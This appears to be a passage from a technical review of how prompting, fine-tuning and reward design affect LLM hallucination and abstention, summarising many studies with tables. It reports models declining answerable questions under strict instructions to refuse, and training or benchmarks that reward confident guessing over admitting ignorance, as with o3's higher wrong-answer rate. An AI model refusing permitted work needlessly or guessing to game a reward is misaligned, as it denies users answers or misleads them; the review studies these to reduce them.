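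Under I-CALM, the models did not follow the payoffs the prompt announced. With 0.4 points for declining, an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right exceeds 70%, but only 65% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right, 68% of Gemini's and 49% of Llama's. By the prompt's scoring, all three would have scored higher by declining every question. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 mini answered few questions but got 78% of those right, so it scored higher than it would have by declining them all. Zong and colleagues treat such heavy abstention as a defect, and for a general assistant it is. But where a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the plain instruction is better for GPT-5 mini.

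Changing the size of the rewards and penalties also had uneven effects. In a further test on GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 left the proportion of wrong answers among those given at about 42%, although the confidence needed to justify answering rose above 99%. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 reduced the proportion to 28.5%. The model still gave 68% of the right answers it had, even though declining now earned 40 points and a right answer only 1. Moon, whose models ignored the size of the reward, suggests that the two studies can be reconciled because the presence of a reward for declining may matter more than its size.

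### Answerable questions wrongly declined

Instructions to decline also make models abstain unnecessarily when the prompt includes source text. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested three older OpenAI models on 50 items. Ten items included enough text to answer the question. The model should have declined the other 40 because the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or because the prompt called for a confident answer without any support.

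Hintsanen compared an instruction to abstain with a software gate. The gate calculates a support deficit,

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3,

where A is the agreement among three sampled answers, P is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a paraphrase, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if S exceeds 0.55. The composite method blocks an answer if either the model or the gate objects.

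| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

These figures are the shares of items on which the model hallucinated. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each also declined one of the ten answerable questions. The gate let all ten through, but for these two models it missed seven of the ten cases in which two sources contradicted each other. In the missed cases, the model picked one source and consistently repeated its answer. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for such cases, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give a deficit of 0.54, just under the limit.

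Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms, but the results support this only weakly. For two of the three models the composite did no better than the instruction alone, and for GPT-3.5-turbo the difference was one item. The composite also makes about 22 model calls per question. The test items favour caution, since a program that declined all 50 would have scored 80%, the same as the gate with GPT-4o-mini.

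A second test gave the models 100 questions with no source text and counted any answer as a hallucination, even a true one. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini followed the instruction to decline on all 100 questions, while GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62. Adding the gate raised GPT-3.5-turbo to 100, so the gate may be most useful with models that follow instructions poorly.

Ten answerable questions are too few to estimate how often an instruction causes needless abstentions. *MARO* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about Korean policy reports, uses 90. In each run, one configuration with a strict instruction to refuse declined all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 or 19 of the answerable ones. In about half of those 18 or 19 cases, the system had retrieved the evidence it needed, so the instruction probably caused the refusal. In the rest, the search had missed the evidence.

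### Setting the level of caution

These experiments support using an instruction to make a model more cautious, but not to hold it to a particular error rate. A developer who writes "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" can expect many models to give fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The 90% threshold does not determine how many of either the model will give. The same instruction may change little in one model and make another decline almost every question, so the developer has to measure both right and wrong answers on questions like those the application will receive.

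Another option is to let software apply the threshold. Moon asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the probability it gave to "yes" into an estimated chance of being right. Software released only the answers whose estimated chance was above the threshold. This guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more answers, which prompting could not guarantee. The method's performance still depends on the questions used for the conversion. With estimates fitted to the test questions, it clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50%. With estimates fitted to TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, it did worse than the prompt at 75%. A later section covers thresholds with a proved limit on errors.

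The strongest models of late 2026 may follow stated thresholds more closely than the models in these studies. The commercial models in the *Nature* study and the main I-CALM test had all come out by March 2026, and Moon's models were small. The AA-Omniscience leaderboard covers newer models, but they all get the same instruction about admitting ignorance, so its scores can't show how much the instruction contributes.

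Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold in real prompts, so even a model that followed every stated threshold would often have none to follow. Tests that leave the scoring unstated are therefore closer to ordinary use. A developer can include a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions for every conversation, but one penalty may not suit every question. Someone asking for the maximum dose of a drug might be answering a quiz question or about to give an injection, and the model would have to judge from the conversation how serious a mistake would be.

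## Fine-tuning to teach new facts

An instruction can make a model decline a question about last month's events, but it can't supply the missing facts. Further training on text that states those facts can teach them to the model. This works only if the model can recall the facts when a user asks about them, and it can damage the model's existing knowledge.

### What a training step changes

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants. The penalty is −ln p, as in pretraining, but p is now the probability of that answer. Software moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty:

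θ ← θ + η ∇ ln p(answer | prompt)

Here θ stands for the weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After several passes over the training set, called *epochs*, p might rise from 1% to 90%, which cuts the penalty from 4.6 to 0.1. Continued pretraining takes the same kind of step on ordinary documents and applies the penalty to every token.

Fine-tuning makes certain words more probable after certain other words, rather than adding an entry to a list of facts. Training a model to predict "Princeton" after "Anya Forger was born in" also makes "Princeton" more probable after "Which city does Anya Forger come from?" only if the network computes both probabilities in much the same way.

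### The reversal curse

Fine-tuning fails most clearly when a question reverses the order of the training text. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One group of 30 facts put the name first, and another group put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that all kept the same order.

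| Order in training | Questions in that order | Questions in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% right | 0.0% right |
| Description, then name | 96.7% right | 0.1% right |

When a question gave the description, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name from the training set, so voting over many samples would not have recovered it. Using larger models, more data and extra facts stated in both orders made no difference. Yet GPT-4 could easily reverse such a statement when the statement was in the prompt.

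GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named correctly, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal personal information.

The training method affects how well models do on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta trained models on every text twice, the second time with the word order reversed but names left intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). The training text now contained both directions, so these models did far better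 on reversal tasks without having learned to infer one direction from the other.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Recall can fail even when the question runs in the same direction as the text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small networks from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked the same questions about the other half.

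With one biography per person, the networks could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. Most of those successes were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A network with 682 million weights that had read each biography 1,350 times failed as well. What helped was variety in the text:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
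|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the network's internal state at successive points in a biography. In networks that had seen one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The network had tied the employer to all the preceding details, roughly as "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply those other details. Shuffling makes the person's name the only thing that reliably comes before the employer. In networks trained on five shuffled rewordings,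 the classifier could read all six facts as soon as the person's name had appeared.

Giving only some people several varied biographies improved recall for the others too. Mixing questions and answers into the training text from the start also raised accuracy to 86.6% with one biography per person.

Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to rewrite important text before pretraining, because waiting until fine-tuning is often too late. However, their networks were trained only on biographies, and later experiments that trained larger models on rewritten text were more encouraging.

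### Known and unknown facts

Teaching a model new facts can make it worse at recalling old ones. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions built from the Wikidata database.

They first had to determine which facts the model already had. They put each question into ten prompts with different worked examples, and from each prompt took one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They used these 170 answers to place the question in one of four categories.

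| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | greedy answer right for all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | greedy answer right for some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | greedy answer never right, but some samples right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
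| Unknown | no answer right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs it reproduced every answer in the training set. With half the examples unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% near the peak to 38.8% at the end. Removing the unknown examples had almost no effect on peak accuracy but prevented most of the later decline.

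A straight-line formula describes the results fairly well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, as shares of the training set. If the model learns every example, the formula gives 44.2% when all of them are known and 28.6% when all are unknown. The harm extended to seven kinds of question that the training set did not contain, where the coefficients were 3.2 for K and −3.0 for U, so learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

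Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown examples, then tested it on highly known questions, which it had answered correctly with all ten prompts before fine-tuning. It answered 95.6% of them correctly when training was stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 epochs. Missing knowledge in pretraining therefore can't explain the errors.

Training on "maybe known" facts produced the highest accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known ones, mainly because the model became better at answering other "maybe known" questions. Fine-tuning can therefore help a model recall what it already knows while being a poor way to teach it new facts.

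Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and only on short answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites other controlled studies that found the same harm in long answers and in the individual claims of instruction data. Some developers have acted on the finding. Meta, for example, kept the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models consistent with what the models had learned in pretraining.

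### Why new facts disturb old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tracked accuracy on a separate set of highly known facts. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, this accuracy reached 93% while the model was learning the format of the answers, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set had only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

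The 2024 experiment had suggested that a model rewarded in training for answers it has no basis for may learn to give baseless answers generally. Another possible explanation was limited capacity, with new facts displacing old ones. Kaplan and colleagues add a third, interference between facts that the network represents in similar ways.

To separate these explanations, they taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, accuracy on the separate set fell by 39 points when the names looked real, but never by more than 4 points with identifiers. Learning either kind took up room in the model and rewarded it for giving answers it had no basis for, so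 neither that habit nor a lack of room can explain the difference.

Replacing parts of the realistic names with random characters gave intermediate results. The table shows how closely the network's internal representations of the invented names resembled those of real cities before training, and how much damage training on 10,000 new facts then did.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy |
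|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simplified model of memory explains the pattern. When the network learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of each possible answer y to a question about Milan changes by

η × (effect of the step on y) × (overlap between Bergadena and Milan).

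The step raises the score of "Greece" for every place whose representation resembles Bergadena's. One such step rarely changes an answer, but thousands can raise some wrong country above Italy. The facts most at risk are those whose right answer had only a narrow lead. Kaplan and colleagues use this model to predict which conditions will cause more forgetting, but not how much forgetting they will cause.

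In the 2024 experiment, learning the locations of places harmed answers about founders, which interference between similar names doesn't obviously explain. Part of the reason may be that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an experiment in which this happened. A habit of guessing may also contribute.

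Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. To teach a format or style without new facts, they trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. To teach new facts, they used *self-distillation*. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and continued training on everything, adding a penalty when the model's probabilities departed from the copy's.

| Training method | New facts learned | Separate known facts right |
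|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all weights | 95% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| Self-distillation | at least 93% | 91% |
| Ordinary, known facts only | none offered | 96% |

Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction data, in which facts appear only incidentally. Standard training lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, self-distillation by 1.7 and attention-only training by 0.9. Forgetting therefore looks avoidable, at least in models with up to 8 billion weights. But each new fact was tested only with the question the model had trained on, so these results don't show that the model can use the fact in other forms.

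### Rewriting a small collection of documents

Companies usually have documents rather than lists of questions and answers, and each document may state a fact only once. Training directly on such text teaches a model little. In *KItCAT* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way on four sets of documents correctly answered an average of 17.6% of the questions about them.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used another model, GPT-4, to expand a small collection of texts into a large one. They started with the 265 articles and short books in QuALITY, a reading test, which total 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote passages about how pairs and triplets of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as in the original texts.

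Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the new passages and tested it on four-choice questions without showing it the texts. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, with each doubling of the number of training tokens adding about the same number of points. Accuracy rose much more slowly with plain paraphrases, and training on the original 1.3 million tokens made the model worse.

The passages contained no information that was not in the source. Yang and colleagues explain the gain by supposing that a model memorises only the connections it reads. If one page links A with B and another links B with C, the model learns those two links but not the one between A and C, until a new passage states it. Under this assumption, accuracy after t passages is approximately

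p + C × (1 − Σₖ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ),

where p is the share of links in the source and C sets how many more a reader could deduce. Links of type k make up a share μₖ of these, and each new passage has a chance aₖ of adding one of them. The curve rises quickly, then slowly, and finally levels off. Rewriting can repeat a fact that the source states once, but it can't supply one that the source leaves out.

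Later methods have tried to make the rewriting more efficient. In *Active Reading*, a method from Meta, the model devises its own ways to study each document. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 8 billion weights scored 66% on SimpleQA questions based on Wikipedia after studying the relevant pages this way. The paper's comparison implies that plain fine-tuning scored about 16%. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, Active Reading scored 26% and plain fine-tuning about 10%. These are large gains, but the model still missed about a third of the SimpleQA questions after training on documents that contained the answers.

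### The same facts in the prompt

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and put the documents in the prompt. When there are too many to fit, software searches them for passages that resemble the question and adds only those to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or *retrieval* for short.

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, strongly favoured retrieval. It tested models on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States that had happened after their training ended. Mistral 7B answered 48% correctly without help, 50% after training on the relevant Wikipedia text, 59% after training on that text and ten paraphrases, and 88% with retrieval. Fine-tuning could also make retrieval less effective. Llama 2 scored 59% with retrieval alone, but 33% with retrieval after training on the original text.

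Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested what a model can infer from facts it is given. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the celebrity facts from the reversal experiment, either by fine-tuning or all at once in the prompt. The model then had to pick the right name for each description from four options. It was almost always right with the facts in the prompt, but almost always wrong after plain fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it tended to choose names that had come last in its training sentences.

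The gap was smaller when Lampinen and colleagues tested a web of facts about invented animals and objects, in which several statements could support the same conclusion. Plain fine-tuning allowed some reversals in this test. When the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, putting everything in the prompt gave little advantage over fine-tuning.

They then used prompting to improve the training data. They put the facts in a model's prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and inferences that linked different documents, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched prompting on the celebrity facts and beat it on several other tests. In Berglund's experiment, 30 paraphrases had not helped with reversals because none of them changed the order. Here, the useful additions were conclusions the model had already drawn with the text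 in its prompt.

The newest direct comparison, from Amazon, uses similar synthetic data and still finds that prompting works better. *Where Should a Document Live* (Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on five kinds of document. In the main test, the model received the right document for each question, either as text in the prompt or through weights trained on it. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

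| Where the facts are | Patient records | Stories and articles | Research papers | Company accounts | IT support notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not supplied | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| In the prompt | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| In a LoRA addition | 75.3 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
| In all the weights | 69.0 | 72.8 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 59.8 |

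Training came close on support notes and fell furthest behind on company accounts, where a question may depend on several exact figures from a table. Training all the weights scored low partly because it damaged other abilities, such as writing an answer in the required format.

The method worked less well with several documents at once. Each document had its own LoRA adapter, and the system averaged the adapters for the documents the search returned. On company accounts, accuracy fell from 34.5% with one retrieved passage to 4.9% with three. A single adapter trained on every document reached only 13.0%. When the passages were put in the prompt instead, accuracy held steady or improved as more were added.

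Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues also tested an intermediate method. It stores a compressed record of the network's calculations from reading a document and loads that record in place of the text. The two versions of this method averaged 70.6 and 73.4. Much of the drop in score with LoRA therefore seems to come from putting the facts in the weights, not from removing the text.

### Where fine-tuning wins

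Training can beat retrieval if the developer puts enough resources into it. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that earlier rewriting methods levelled off below retrieval on QuALITY, even with 700 million tokens. Scores stalled when models were trained on only documents or only question-and-answer pairs, but kept improving with an equal mixture of the two, reaching 67.0% against about 65% for retrieval. With more varied documents, the trained models beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and question set.

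The mixture probably works because one half teaches the facts and the other teaches the model to answer questions. Training on questions about medical records helped a model recall facts from QuALITY's stories, so practice at answering carries over between subjects. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's result from mixing questions into the biographies.

Han's result and Amazon's conflict less than they seem to. Both used QuALITY and the same patient records, but Han and colleagues compared training with retrieval, which can miss the relevant passage, while the Amazon test put the right document in the prompt. Han's training sets were also far larger relative to the source. Fine-tuning is therefore most likely to work when search is unreliable and the developer can generate hundreds of synthetic tokens for each original one. Larger models need fewer. Han and colleagues estimate that a model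 with 14 billion weights needs 102 times the original text to match retrieval, while one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times.

A fine-tuned model also uses less compute per question, since it doesn't have to read a patient record of 11,700 tokens every time. But it has to answer many questions before those savings make up for the compute used in training. GPT-4 generated 455 million tokens of training data for Yang and colleagues, which is as many tokens as putting a 5,000-token article into a prompt 91,000 times, and training on them took additional compute.

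Combining training with retrieval often works best. Yang's trained model scored 62.6% with retrieval, compared with 60.4% for the original model with retrieval and 56.2% for training alone. Han and colleagues report an average relative gain of 9.1% from the combination over retrieval alone. Ovadia got the opposite result after training on a small amount of plain text, so whether the combination helps seems to depend on the quality of the training data.

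Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when the model has the knowledge but uses it inconsistently. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* recommends putting missing, outdated or private information in the prompt, and fine-tuning for format, tone and consistent behaviour. In its example, GPT-4 corrects mistakes in Icelandic sentences. The model's score for similarity to the reference corrections rose from 62 to 70 with three worked examples in the prompt, and to 87 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Adding retrieved examples to the fine-tuned model lowered the score by four points.

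### What training cannot promise

Low loss on the training text is not evidence that users will be able to retrieve a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks reproduced biographies almost word for word but failed nine in ten questions about them. A developer can test each important fact with several wordings and in both directions, but a user may still ask in a way the developer didn't test.

Checking that old facts have survived is harder, because nobody has a list of everything a model could recall before fine-tuning. Standard benchmarks may not reveal the loss. In the Amazon experiments, LoRA preserved the model's scores in mathematics, programming, following instructions and general knowledge. Yet when Kaplan and colleagues tracked specific known facts, LoRA protected them little better than ordinary fine-tuning did. Their own remedy still lost about two points on average, and a hospital can't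 tell from an average whether the doses it relies on are among the losses.

Facts learned in training also go out of date. A developer can correct a document in the prompt by editing it, but Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues note that facts stored in the weights are harder to inspect or update. Further training on a new fact may change the model's answers to some questions but not others. If a company appoints a new chief executive and the training text always names the company before the person, the model may name the right person when asked who runs the company. But when asked what the previous chief executive does, it may still say that person runs the company.

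## Fine-tuning to change when the model answers

Developers can also use fine-tuning to prevent wrong answers without teaching the model new facts. They train it to keep giving answers that are probably right and to decline or leave out those that probably aren't. Users can ask for the same behaviour in a prompt, but models follow such prompts unevenly. Training can make it the default.

### Examples of "I don't know"

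The simplest training examples pair a question with an admission of ignorance. The question must be one the model being trained can't answer, because otherwise the example teaches it to withhold a fact it knows. Developers therefore test the model before writing the examples.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked a model every question in a training set and checked its answers against the reference answers. Each fine-tuning example gave the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right, or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Another version didn't use reference answers to sort the questions. It sampled several replies to each question and marked the question as uncertain when they disagreed. After training, the models were more accurate on the questions they answered without expressing doubt. They also expressed doubt on kinds of task that the training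 set didn't include.

Gekhman and colleagues tested such training in their experiment on unknown facts. When half the training examples were unknown to the model and training stopped early, the model answered every test question and got 43% right. The researchers then replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". The model trained on these changed examples answered about 59% of the test questions and got about 62% of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, instead of 43 and 57. Losing 7 right answers to avoid 35 wrong ones is a good exchange unless wrong answers do very little harm.

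*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways the labels can go wrong. Two similar questions may get opposite labels because the model happened to answer only one of them correctly. Fine-tuning also changes what the model can recall, so the model may become able to answer a question that its training examples still mark as unknown. Both problems can lead the model to decline questions it could have answered.

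### Training on fact-checked text

Refusing to answer is a crude way to avoid errors in a long answer. If 15 of 20 statements in a biography are true, the reader would be better served by a biography that leaves out the other five than by no biography.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained Llama models to write more factual text. They sampled several biographies of the same person, split each one into claims and estimated how many were true. One method checked the claims against Wikipedia. The other, which used no outside source, turned each claim into a question, sampled answers from the model and used their consistency as a measure of confidence.

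The researchers then paired the biographies and used *direct preference optimisation* to favour the more accurate one in each pair. For a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, the penalty is

−ln σ(β [ln(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − ln(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))]).

Here p is a text's current probability, p₀ is its probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected one.

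| Version of Llama 2 7B | True claims per biography | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on sample answers | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 75% |
| Preference training, Wikipedia check | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Preference training, model's own confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |

The Wikipedia method reduced the share of false claims by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions, compared with Meta's chat version. The model in the last row received no outside information about which claims were true, yet it made less than half as many false claims as the version fine-tuned on sample answers, and only slightly fewer true ones. The original model's probabilities must already have distinguished many of its doubtful claims from its sound ones.

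*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined why ordinary fine-tuning makes models less factual. Unfamiliar facts in the sample answers are part of the cause, and could make the model less accurate even when the samples were more accurate than its own answers. The systems that score answers also tend to give higher scores to longer, more detailed ones. The researchers therefore used the model's own answers as examples for factual questions and added a separate reward for factuality. The factuality score rose by 5.6 points over standard training, while the model followed instructions about as well as before.

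### Rewards for declining

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader gives each one a reward. One common method samples a group of replies to the same question. A group of ten might contain three right answers, five wrong ones and two of "I don't know". The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and training then makes replies with above-average rewards more probable.

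| Reply | Reward for right answers only | Compared with the average | Reward with a penalty | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.7 | 1 | +1.2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.8 |

If only right answers earn a reward, training discourages "I don't know" as much as a false answer. The model learns to guess, because only a guess has a chance of being rewarded. Deducting one point for a false answer puts "I don't know" above the average reward. If the model never samples the right answer to a question, rewarding only right answers gives every reply 0, and the model learns nothing from that question. With the penalty, training still favours "I don't know" over a false answer.

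In *TruthRL*, Zhepei Wei and colleagues at Meta and several universities (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Compared with training that rewarded only right answers, this method reduced hallucinations by 28.9% and produced a 21.1% improvement in a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. More elaborate rewards did no better.

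The size of the penalty determines how cautious the model becomes. Mohamadi and colleagues found that stating penalties in prompts had little effect, so they put them into the training reward instead. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a small penalty answered nearly everything, while one trained with a large penalty often declined. Each did best when the test used the penalty it had trained with. A developer therefore has to choose the penalty before training, or train several models and pass a question to a less cautious one whenever a more cautious one declines.

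### Rewards for honest confidence

Another option is to have the model state its confidence and let the user or the software decide what to do with the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

R = c − (s − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability q of being right, the average reward is highest when s = q. At that point it equals q², so the model gains both from finding a more probable answer and from stating its probability honestly.

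The table shows the average reward for an answer with a 30% or 80% chance of being right. Declining earns 0 under the first two rewards.

| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Penalty of 1 for wrong answers | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stating 30% confidence | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, stating 80% confidence | −0.16 | 0.64 |

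The reward for right answers favours answering whether the model has a 30% or an 80% chance of being right. With the penalty for wrong answers, the model should decline at 30% and answer at 80%. RLCR favours answering in both cases and stating the matching confidence.

The squared term matters because a logarithmic penalty, which also rewards honest confidence, can grow without limit. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that honestly states 30% confidence would score 0.3 − 0.61, or −0.31, on average. It could score 0 by instead giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the squared penalty, such an answer never scores higher than an honest attempt.

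Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on a model with 7 billion weights. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, ordinary training with rewards for right answers gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. RLCR gave slightly lower accuracy, 62.1%, but a much lower calibration error, 0.03. RLCR doesn't remove wrong answers by itself, so someone still has to set a confidence threshold below which the application withholds answers.

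### Benchmarks and the habit of guessing

Rewarding only right answers would explain why models guess, but companies rarely publish the rewards they use. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested the effect directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Standard reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced the rate at which models declined unanswerable problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable, and rewarding the model for saying so, reversed much of this drop with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

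OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, are the best-known commercial case. Their system card includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, which the models answered without web search.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (the predecessor) | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

Compared with o1, o3 gave 12 more right answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones. The company wrote that it needed more research to find the cause. It expected o4-mini to do worse because small models know less. The figures are consistent with training having rewarded guessing, but they don't prove it.

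Kalai and colleagues extend the argument from rewards to benchmarks. Benchmark scores influence which data, network designs and training methods a company keeps, so a test that counts only right answers can encourage guessing even if nobody uses it as a training reward. In the 2025 OpenAI preprint of their paper, they surveyed ten popular evaluations, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its ten-point scale might still rank an admission of ignorance below a helpful-sounding answer with errors. They argue that adding another hallucination test would do little while the main tests continue to penalise models for admitting uncertainty.

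Xing (2025), in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, replies that users are the larger obstacle. People used to confident answers might leave a chatbot that often said "I don't know", and estimating confidence by sampling several answers makes each reply more expensive. If Xing is right, companies would have reason to train models to guess even if every benchmark penalised guessing. The two explanations are compatible, since a preference for confident answers can affect both product decisions and the human ratings used in fine-tuning.

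Models may also guess because they can't tell what they don't know, in which case better scoring would achieve little. The results of Tian and RLCR count against this, because both methods used information the models already had. But Moon's results suggest that better scoring may not be enough, since the small models failed to apply a threshold even when the prompt told them their chance of being right. Better incentives therefore seem useful, but developers also have to find training that gets models to respond to them.

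Some incentives have begun to change. Artificial Analysis now gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models, with two-thirds of that share for accuracy and one-third for avoiding hallucination. If those weights apply to the published percentages, another guess would raise the score of a model with 48 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 50 abstentions only if the guess had at least an even chance of being right. But several other tests in the index give credit only for a correct result.

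### How a network decides to answer

A study of the calculations inside networks suggests why a model may guess despite having some indication that it shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They compared the scores of possible first tokens just before the model began to reply:

Δ = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention.

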